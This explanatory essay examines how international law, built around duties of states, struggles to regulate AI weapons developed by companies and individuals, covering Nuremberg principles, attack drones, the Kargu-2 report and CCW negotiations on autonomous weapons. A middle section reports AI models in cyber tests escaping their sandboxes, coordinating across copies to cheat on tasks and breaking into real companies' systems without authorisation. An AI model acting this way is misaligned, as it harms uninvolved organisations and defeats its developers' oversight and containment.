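# Privately Developed AI Weapons and the Limits of State-Based International Regulation

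## How international law assigns duties to states, people and companies

A privately developed AI weapon is a weapon that uses artificial intelligence, or an AI model that can serve as a weapon, designed by a company, group or individual rather than an organ of a state. International law places most of its duties on states. It reaches companies and individuals indirectly. Governments promise one another to control certain conduct, then do so through their own laws, inspectors and courts.

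That arrangement depends on governments knowing what private parties build and being able to stop them, but in AI the private parties are ahead of governments. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) argues that the technology is moving economic and, increasingly, political power from governments to companies. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. This count shows that companies design most of these models, but it is only a rough measure of power, and Chesterman concedes that some authoritarian governments use AI, and the companies that make it, to strengthen their own control.

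### Who counts as a subject of international law

A subject of international law is a body that holds rights or duties directly under international law. In national law, the same idea is called legal personality. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) explains that most national legal systems recognise two kinds of person: natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are non-human entities, such as companies, that have certain rights and duties under the law. Scholars and law reform bodies have proposed recognising AI systems as legal persons too, mainly to settle who pays when a driverless car causes harm, but for now the duties have to fall on somebody else.

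A company is thus a legal person in national courts. Discussion of whether it is also one under international law usually starts with the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an advisory opinion (a formal but non-binding answer to a legal question). The UN General Assembly had asked whether the UN could bring an international claim against a state after one of the UN's agents suffered injury on duty. States could bring such claims, but the UN Charter did not settle whether an organisation could.

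The International Court of Justice concluded that the UN was a subject of international law, meaning that it was "capable of possessing international rights and duties" and could defend its rights by bringing claims. The judges noted that the member states had given the UN its own organs and tasks, and had promised to assist it and carry out the decisions of its Security Council. The members had also accepted a 1946 convention that created rights and duties between each of them and the UN, and the judges found it hard to see how that convention could operate unless both sides were international persons. The judges also reasoned, more practically, that the UN could not do its work if a claim needed fifty-eight or more foreign ministries to act together.

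This did not make the UN a state. The judges wrote that a state has "the totality" of international rights and duties, while an organisation has those that its purposes and functions call for. They also wrote that subjects of law can differ in their nature and in the extent of their rights, depending on "the needs of the community". States have therefore not been the only subjects of international law since at least 1949, although they are often described that way. They are the main subjects, and the only ones with the full set of rights and duties.

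The reasoning is somewhat circular, because the Court inferred legal personality from rights and duties that states had already conferred. Recognizing a body as a legal person therefore cannot settle which duties it ought to have. To determine whether a company owes a particular duty under international law, a lawyer still has to find the rule that imposes it.

### Individuals since Nuremberg

Such rules exist for individuals. The International Military Tribunal (1946), which tried the major German war criminals at Nuremberg, heard the defence argue that international law concerns the acts of sovereign states and provides no punishment for individuals. The Tribunal rejected this argument, stating that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". It cited *Ex parte Quirin*, a 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court applied the law of war to people who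 had landed in the United States to spy and sabotage. It also cited the Hague Convention of 1907, which prohibited poisoned weapons, among other things. Although the Convention named no crime, fixed no sentence and set up no court, military tribunals had punished individuals for breaking its rules.

The UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the principles of the Nuremberg judgment in December 1946. Four years later the UN's International Law Commission restated them as seven principles, which the Nuremberg Municipal Museums reprint in *Birth of international criminal law*. Under the first, any person who commits an act that is a crime under international law is responsible for it and liable to punishment, so the principle covers programmers as well as generals.

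These duties, however, cover only grave crimes such as war crimes and crimes against humanity, and they do not forbid a person to design a dangerous product. Although an individual can owe them directly to the international community, enforcing them still requires states to create courts and arrest suspects. The Nuremberg judges explained that the powers that created the Tribunal had done together what any one of them might have done alone.

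Non-state armed groups, which are organised groups that fight but are not part of a state's forces, have direct duties under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. IHL includes Article 3, common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which binds each party to a civil war, including the rebels.

### Companies have some rights and few duties

The Nuremberg judges were referring to states when they made their remark about abstract entities, but companies are abstract entities too. A later tribunal tried managers of the chemical company IG Farben, but not the company itself, and repeated the remark in its judgment, which the Mazal Library reproduces.

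The majority view is still that corporations do not, in principle, have international legal personality, as the international lawyer James Crawford put it. The Lieber Institute's *The Role of the Private Sector in Ensuring Respect for IHL* quotes him and concludes that a company supplying weapons to a belligerent has no duty under Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the law of war by others, because only states that have joined the Conventions owe that duty.

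*Horizontal Human Rights Law* (Knox, 2017) reports the conventional view that human rights law, too, creates "few or no private duties", though it adds that critics have regularly challenged this. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) concludes that international human rights law does not oblige private AI developers to take precautions, even against a catastrophe. The UN's principles on business and human rights are not legally binding. In March 2024, the General Assembly passed its first resolution on regulating AI, which was also non-binding. Chesterman observes that it calls on member states to refrain from using AI systems that unduly endanger human rights, but merely "encourages" the private sector to obey the laws that already apply.

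Not everybody accepts that companies fall outside international law. Alvarez (2011), in *Are Corporations “Subjects” of International Law?*, grants that by the Court's 1949 test a corporation looks as much like a subject as an individual or an international organisation does. He lists the evidence given in a widely used American casebook: companies bring claims directly against states in investment arbitration, have helped to set international telecommunications standards, and have been targets of Security Council sanctions. Some American judges went further. In 2003 a federal judge held, in a suit against the oil company Talisman Energy, that corporations could be liable for genocide and war crimes, reasoning that what the law forbids one person to do, it also forbids a group organised for profit to do. Crawford, as an expert witness, objected that courts had generally not found corporations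 liable under international law outside this line of American cases. The Talisman plaintiffs eventually lost for lack of proof, and later American rulings have narrowed such suits.

Alvarez thinks the argument over whether to call companies subjects of international law is "at best a distraction", and that people who want to hold companies to account should be slow to ask for that status. He has a point, because under the Court's definition a subject can hold rights and bring claims as well as owe duties, and companies have so far acquired rights more readily than duties.

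States could close the gap by writing direct duties for companies into a treaty. In 2003 a UN sub-commission approved draft Norms that would have given companies human rights duties within their "spheres of activity and influence". John Ruggie, whom the UN later appointed to work on the subject, recounts that the sub-commission's parent body never adopted them. He saw pitfalls in giving corporations the same range of duties as states. The obstacle was governments' choice, since nothing in the nature of a company prevents it from owing duties under international law.

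### Three kinds of privately developed AI weapon

Privately developed AI weapons include more than the "killer robots" of public debate. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, and either a government laboratory or a company can build one. A private AI model that helps a human hacker break into a power station is not autonomous in this sense, but it can serve as a weapon.

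Defence firms build the most familiar privately developed AI weapons, such as attack drones whose software recognises targets. The firms usually design these weapons for a defence ministry, so at least one government knows about them before they are used. The buyer may have to conduct a weapons review, which is a legal check before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires this review of states that have joined the protocol. The seller will normally need a licence to export the weapon.

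General models with weapon-like abilities start as products for ordinary use. They are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or harmful uses. For example, a model that finds software flaws for the owner to repair will also find them for an intruder. No government has to order such a model, and its developer may never have intended to make a weapon. If the developer publishes the trained parameters, making the model open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

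Individuals and armed groups can assemble an AI weapon from parts, such as a hobby drone, a camera and a downloaded model. Each part may be lawful to sell, and regulators may have no factory to inspect and no licence application to refuse.

In practice, the roles of states, companies and civilians overlap. *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) describes armed forces that turn to technology companies for cybersecurity, computing power and communication networks, and civilian computer experts who attack the enemy's systems. A firm can become important to a war without selling anything that looks like a weapon. In *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024), published on its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, the International Committee of the Red Cross tells businesses of any kind, not only arms dealers and technology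 companies, to be ready to seek advice on the law of war.

### From a treaty to a private party in five links

Companies owe few duties directly under international law, so a treaty normally applies to them through a series of five steps taken by states. The central step is national legislation. According to the Lieber Institute, international humanitarian law can bind corporations indirectly, through the legislation of the states where they are incorporated or operate.

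1. *States agree.* Governments negotiate a rule and consent to it. This link breaks when agreement comes late or never: the expert group on autonomous weapons under the CCW, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, ended a three-year mandate in September 2026 by adopting a report, as a United Nations transcript records, when such weapons had already reached the battlefield in Ukraine, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

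2. *States legislate.* Each government turns the rule into national law, with offences, licences and a regulator. This link breaks when a government stays out of the treaty or joins and passes no law, and Chesterman found in 2025 that states outside the European Union were wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage.

3. *States detect.* Officials find out who is building or selling what the law forbids. This link breaks when there is little to see, and Chesterman contrasts atomic bombs, which are expensive to build and hard to hide, with weaponised AI, which "promises to be neither".

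4. *States enforce.* Regulators and prosecutors stop the conduct or punish it. This link breaks when the wrongdoer lives beyond their reach or can outspend them, as technology companies have done in antitrust and intellectual property cases, where Chesterman judges government lawyers "hopelessly outgunned".

5. *States answer to other states.* A government that failed in its duties owes an account, and perhaps reparation, to the states that suffered, either because the private act counts as its own (attribution) or because it did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm (due diligence). This link breaks when the accused government declines to appear, because a claim between states can go to a tribunal only with the consent of both, as the Court noted in 1949.

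A treaty works only if every link does, so even a well-drafted one achieves little if inspectors cannot find the laboratory. The links also operate within one state at a time, so a regulator in one country has no power to search an office in another, and a developer who dislikes one country's law can sometimes move.

Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life already obliges every state to regulate dangerous AI development, public or private, even without an AI treaty. They base the content of that duty on rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, which has required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. For harm across borders, they rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which accepted in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage abroad from activities that begin on its territory. But these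 precedents concern such things as waste sites, reservoirs and environmental damage, and extending them to AI models is Druzin and colleagues' own argument. Even if they are right, governments would still have to pass laws, detect violations and enforce the rules.

### An invented case

The following facts are invented.

A company in State A trains a drone-targeting model, software that lets a drone pick out and follow a target in its camera image. The company releases the model online for anyone to download. A person in State B downloads it and adapts it to steer a small, cheap drone into people. An armed group fighting the government of State C loads the adapted model onto drones and launches them at a town in State C, killing civilians. No government ordered, paid for or took part in any of these steps.

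## What companies, armed groups and individuals can build

The technology in the invented case already exists. Companies sell drones whose software can follow a target and finish an attack after the radio link fails, and hobbyists have built cruder versions in a few hours. There is much less evidence that an armed group has let software choose whom to attack. The most striking advances of 2026 were in general-purpose AI models, several of which broke into real companies' computer systems during tests.

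### Attack drones from private firms

Helsing, a German defence company founded in 2021, announced the HX-2 attack drone in December 2024. The company said the drone could search for, recognise and attack targets without a signal or a continuous data link, and that a human operator would stay in or on the loop for all critical decisions. An operator in the loop approves each attack, while an operator on the loop watches and can step in. An operator can do neither once the drone loses contact, so the human decision has to come earlier, when somebody launches the drone or marks its target.

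The American firm Anduril describes a narrower kind of autonomy in the Bolt-M, a small attack drone it also announced in 2024. The operator picks the target, and the software keeps the drone on course even if the connection drops. A Bolt-M that works this way is not an autonomous weapon system as defined earlier, because a person still selects the target. The HX-2 comes closer to meeting that definition. An inspector would have trouble telling from the outside whether a drone can select its own targets, since both kinds need a camera and a processor, and a software update could turn one kind into the other.

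Technology companies also supply armed forces with software. Leading firms helped develop AI that sifts drone and satellite footage for Project Maven, which began as a Pentagon pilot. Military leaders credit it with greatly cutting the time they need to identify and strike targets. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, cautions that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested, and that errors can lead a system to mistake civilians for targets and miss real threats. Such claims usually come from people who built or bought the system, so a maker's description is better evidence of what the firm wants to sell than of how the weapon performs in battle.

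### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of an autonomous weapon attacking people comes from the civil war in Libya. In its final report to the Security Council, sent under a *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a UN panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli. The panel added that the operators had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without a data link, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

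The passage is ambiguous, though many people read it as the first case of a machine deciding to kill. The word "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted drone made any particular attack. The sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) points out that the panel did not specify whether anybody died. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but denied that the drones, which have autonomous and manual modes, had permission to use AI to select and hit targets. The manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

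The Turkish sources and the manufacturer had an obvious interest in saying so. The panel's methods are a stronger reason for doubt. The French military site Theatrum Belli, in *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, notes that the fighting and the pandemic kept the experts from gathering most of their evidence on site, so they relied largely on testimony and social media. It is hard to see how anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic could have established that no operator was in control. Wreckage seldom shows which mode a drone was in, even when it identifies the model.

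The panel's account is thus reasonable evidence that a drone with an autonomous mode was present in a civil war by 2020, but weak evidence that software chose the victims. The drone is also a poor example of a privately developed weapon, because the Turkish state owns its manufacturer, STM, and the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord was the side using it.

### Armed groups and hobbyists

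Armed groups have used drones for years, mostly with a person at the controls. Islamic State fighters dropped small bombs from shop-bought quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In January 2018 Russia's defence ministry reported that thirteen home-made drones had attacked its bases in Syria by flying to coordinates entered beforehand. Because the attackers had chosen the targets themselves, these drones were closer to slow missiles than to autonomous weapon systems.

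Recognising and following a person is harder, but free software has made it much easier. In March 2024 the engineer Luis Wenus announced that he and a colleague had taken only a few hours to build a small drone that used AI to find people and fly at them. It carried no explosive, and he wrote that he was frightened by how easy it had been to build. A short demonstration in good conditions is far from a dependable weapon, which would have to cope with darkness, smoke, jamming and people who hide, without killing its owners. Still, the demonstration makes the example of the person in State B, who adapts a downloaded model to steer a cheap drone, fairly plausible.

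An attacker who does not care who is hit, such as a group that wants to terrorise a town, can use a much simpler system than armed forces that try to obey the law of war. Those forces need a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which is difficult to build and test.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A private company that develops general AI models can hold a capability that governments want. On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic also had a dispute with the Pentagon that year over military uses of its models.

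Anthropic limited access to the model to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing instead of offering it to the public, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026). The companies used the model to look for flaws in their own software, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, but Anthropic had decided who could use the model.

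The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills an attacker needs. One is finding a weakness in a program, and the other is developing an exploit, a way to use that weakness to make the program do something its owner has not authorised.

Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at developing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, into an index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement, especially in simulated attacks that take many steps.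 In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it once.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them. Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data over networks, offers a comparison because its maintainers had reportedly run several other AI scanners before. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did notably better than the earlier tools.

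Sceptics doubted that this would matter much in practice. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears looked overstated a month after the release. But a month without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a model that only a few companies could use. The sceptics had a better argument in GPT-5.5, whose launch also caused no catastrophe. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, matched Mythos Preview in outside tests. Epoch AI thinks that some comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were misleading, because they used an early version of Anthropic's model or tests on which both models already scored near the maximum.

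Axios also suggested that the effect of these models might depend more on how well people direct them and check their work than on fully autonomous hacking. That reading was sensible in May 2026 but needed revising by the end of July.

### Models that broke into real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. The models got around the controls that separated them from the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many copies of an unreleased research model were supposed to work separately but exchanged messages and divided up the work. Without being told to attack the platform, they exploited previously unknown flaws, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's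 servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The models were trying to cheat on the test, which had 898 tasks, by finding the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the copies' messages. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar abilities.

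A government inspecting from outside would find such conduct harder to detect than OpenAI did, because OpenAI owned the computers and had records of what the models were doing. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet use in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp their significance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July.

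OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, published a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on fifteen real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

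Anthropic at first regarded these events more as operational failures than as model failures. It changed its mind after a longer investigation, which also uncovered a fourth incident, from January 2026. It concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. When the company recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The company found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or pursued goals beyond the assigned exercise.

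Other developers later confirmed similar incidents. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini stopped each time after identifying the systems as real, and that Google had not thought the incidents warranted public disclosure. Outsiders might never have learned of these cases if other disclosures had not drawn attention to the problem.

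Meta, Google and Anthropic all used the same outside testing firm, Irregular, and the same kind of configuration error let their models reach the internet, so the pattern is narrower than the number of companies suggests. The hacking was also mostly unremarkable, and a competent human intruder could have done it. Anthropic's models relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and an Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that the Meta case involved no "sophisticated cyber action". But the models chose real targets and kept going for hours without anyone directing them, which was new. The OpenAI case is more serious because its models also found their own way to the internet and used previously unknown flaws.

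A model can take unauthorised actions online even without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests without the full protections they put on public products. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked its three main incidents. Such filters help while the developer controls the model, but they offer much less protection once someone else has the trained parameters and can run the model without the filters.

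### Criminal use

Test incidents show what models can do, but not how often criminals use them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a real attack in which an intruder, probably motivated by money, used a set of AI agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The agents dealt with technical problems without an operator. The intruder had broken into the victim's cloud systems before assembling the agents, so AI made the theft faster but does not explain the initial break-in.

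Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted malicious uses of Claude in seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers only the operations that Anthropic detected, so it doesn't measure how common misuse is. But it shows that a private firm can be the first to discover a crime, and that the authorities may depend on the firm to tell them.

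### Biology and chemistry

AI can also suggest dangerous substances. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes an experiment at a small American company that normally used AI to look for medicines. In less than six hours, the company's model produced 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. The researchers made none of them, so the predictions for the new molecules remained untested. Anyone who wanted to use one as a poison would still have needed the ingredients, equipment and skill to make it safely.

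Researchers later tested whether general chatbots could supply some of that skill. In the *Virology Capabilities Test*, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. Judging by these scores alone, members of the public could already get better laboratory advice from a chatbot than from many specialists.

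*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which access to AI models did not significantly improve novices' performance on laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some of the 153 participants could use AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin.

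This is the best evidence for the sceptics, because it measured hands-on work. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than newer ones. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may gain more from expert advice.

### Production, supply and testing

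States keep a large advantage in weapons that require manufacturing. Ukrainian officials said the country produced more than two million drones in 2024. Private firms built most of them, but the government was the main customer, and the army supplied trained pilots, transport and constant testing against enemy jamming. An armed group can copy the software far more easily than it can copy this system of production and support. Its limited production makes its attacks smaller and less reliable, although a few drones are enough to kill civilians in a town.

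The advantage is smaller in hacking, where an attacker needs no factory and can run many copies of a model on rented computers. Keeping the best models in a few companies' hands delays their spread, but probably not for long. Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believe governments can confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

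## What the autonomous weapons talks ask of states and of makers

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. Its 128 parties have protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, but none on autonomy. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on the elements of a possible new instrument, and in November the parties allowed two more years to develop it. The elements mainly cover how armed forces use weapons and include very little about the people who design and sell them.

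### The agreed elements, clause by clause

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, or GGE on LAWS, had to find elements that every party could accept, without deciding whether a future instrument would be binding. It reached agreement on the night of 4 September 2026 (Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). The delegates worked from a draft that the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, differs from the adopted report in several places, but it sets out clause by clause who would have to do what.

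| Clause in the December 2025 draft | Content | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| I.1 | Definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system | Nobody; it sets the scope |
| II.1–5 | Existing law of war applies, including to development | States, parties to a conflict and individuals |
| III.1–3 | Bans on using systems that cannot comply with the law of war, using systems whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and attacking civilians | Whoever uses the weapon in an armed conflict |
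| III.4 | No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of systems that cannot be used lawfully | States |
| III.5–6 | Lawful use, with human judgement and control suited to the context | Whoever uses the weapon |
| III.7 | Chain of command, limits on targets, area and duration, and a way to switch the system off | States |
| III.8 | Attention to all these rules in design, development and use | No named party |
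| IV.1–6 | Legal reviews, testing, training and measures against bias | States |
| V.1 | Responsibility stays with humans | States, parties to a conflict and individuals |
| V.2, V.3 and V.5 | Individual accountability, usable controls, training and investigation of incidents | States |
| V.4 | Prevention and suppression of violations by persons, or on territory, under a state's jurisdiction | States, which must act on private parties |

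No clause in the draft names companies. Clause II.3 places duties under the law of war on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and V.1 repeats the list. An engineer is covered as an individual, but only for what she does in connection with a conflict, which excludes most of her work. The draft refers to business only in clause IV.1, and there to protect it. That clause encourages states to exchange experience of legal reviews, bearing in mind "commercial restrictions on proprietary information".

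The bans on use cover armed groups, because they apply to anybody fighting in an armed conflict. In the invented case, they would forbid the armed group in State C from attacking the town, which the law of war already forbids. They would not require anyone in State A or State B to keep the group from getting the targeting model.

Shortly before the report's adoption, the chair put on record an understanding of how broadly the definition applies. According to a United Nations transcript, a system falls within it if the system "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention, whatever its designer intended. The group considered but did not adopt definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. A firm therefore could not escape the definition by calling its product a surveillance drone. A drone with both manual and autonomous modes,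 as Turkish military sources described the Kargu-2, would count even when somebody flew it by hand. It is less clear whether the definition covers a drone that could select targets only after a software update.

The chair also distinguished between two kinds of order. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets themselves. If they give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and it selects which tanks to hit, the weapon remains within the definition.

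Clause V.4 matters most for private developers. Under it, states "must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations" of international law relating to these weapons. Article 14 of the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines is similar, but it also mentions legislation and requires penal sanctions against people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol. "Persons" can include companies, so V.4 would give governments a reason to pass laws that cover them.

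But a state has a violation to suppress only when someone breaks international law, and designing, selling or publishing targeting software does not in itself break the law of war. In the invented case, the clear violation happens in State C, where the armed group kills civilians. State A could reply that its company broke no rule State A was supposed to enforce. The clause would be much more useful if the text also restricted making or transferring weapons.

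### What the experts removed

The December draft had a restriction of that kind in clause III.4, and the experts dropped it. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September 2026, the chair announced that he had removed paragraph 34, which Austria's delegate said had covered manufacturing. This is almost certainly the same provision, because each was the last prohibition in its draft. Clause III.4 is the last of four in the December version, and the prohibitions in the July 2026 draft ran from paragraph 31 to paragraph 34, according to a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

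The chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He added that the provision might return in future negotiations. Belgium and Brazil joined Austria in regretting the deletion, and Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers and the danger of weapons ending up with someone other than the intended buyer.

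Even in the December draft, the provision was narrow. States were to refrain from making or transferring certain weapons, but unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the provision did not require them to stop companies from doing so. It also covered only systems that nobody could use lawfully. A careful army could lawfully use a drone that follows people, so a government could have allowed the sale of such drones and still complied with the provision.

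The final text also leaves out all references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), so clause III.8 lost the words that applied to makers' work. The experts narrowed the text's scope from international law as a whole to the law of war. They also cut references to ethics and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which engineers largely have to build into a system before a soldier receives it. Mexico had welcomed three of these terms two days before the session ended, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening widely supported provisions. Austria complained afterwards, in another meeting the United Nations transcribed, that a few delegations had proposed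 changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

Türkiye, whose government owns the maker of the Kargu-2, made a point of protecting industry. It joined the consensus on the understanding, which its delegate stated on 4 September, that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require anyone to share source code or training data. Other states did not have to accept this reading, but any government that wants duties for makers in a future protocol can expect to hear it again.

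### Weapons reviews

A weapons review is the most obvious chance for a lawyer to examine a privately designed weapon before anyone uses it. The state that wants the weapon must conduct the review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

A defence ministry usually carries out the Article 36 review, with lawyers, engineers and military officers relying partly on the manufacturer's test data. They establish what the weapon does and how the armed forces intend to use it, then check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, and finally whether it would cause unnecessary suffering or could not be aimed at a military target. The result may be approval, rejection or approval with conditions, such as a ban on using the weapon in towns. Additional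 Protocol I does not require a state to publish its conclusion, and no international body checks it. Article 36 does not bind states outside the protocol, including the United States and Türkiye, although the United States reviews weapons under its own military policy.

Legal reviews typically take place when a ministry is buying a weapon. A notice on the website of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase in which states conduct these reviews and specify how humans will interact with a system. The notice was for a briefing that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held alongside the expert group's March session. By the time a ministry is buying, a company that develops a drone with its own money may have settled most of the design. The reviewers can still refuse the drone or restrict its use, but it is late to ask for a different one.

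Software makes it harder to time reviews, because a drone that passes its review may select targets differently after an update. Under the December draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. Mexico argued in September that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Both ideas would improve the reviews that states already conduct, but they would not create a review where no state is involved.

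The experts disagreed about how firm the duty should be. The draft says that states "should" conduct reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked for that last phrase to be deleted, because the campaign wanted the whole part to be binding. By the last evening the paragraph on reviews apparently used "must", since Türkiye's delegate listed it among the paragraphs that did. The delegate added that Türkiye understood "must" to reflect only the obligations each state already had. On that reading, "must" creates no new duty for a state outside Additional Protocol I.

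A private maker can avoid a review without evading any law. If it sells to a militia or a criminal, no state acquires the weapon, and Article 36 places no duty on the buyer. If it publishes software, there may be no buyer. A general AI model may not look like a weapon when its developer releases it, and a ministry that later adopts it will examine only its own intended use.

In the hypothetical case, no government reviews the targeting model. Even if State A's army had approved the original model for use against tanks, that approval would not cover steering a drone into people in a town. State A could pass a law requiring companies to obtain a legal review before releasing targeting software. Article 36 neither forbids nor requires such a law.

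### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, held from 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argues that a decade of expert talks had already clarified the main issues and that more discussion without a deadline would let the weapons spread before rules were in place.

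The United States proposed instead that the parties spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* also reports that the conference stalled on its first day because Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the session, a demand no other state backed.

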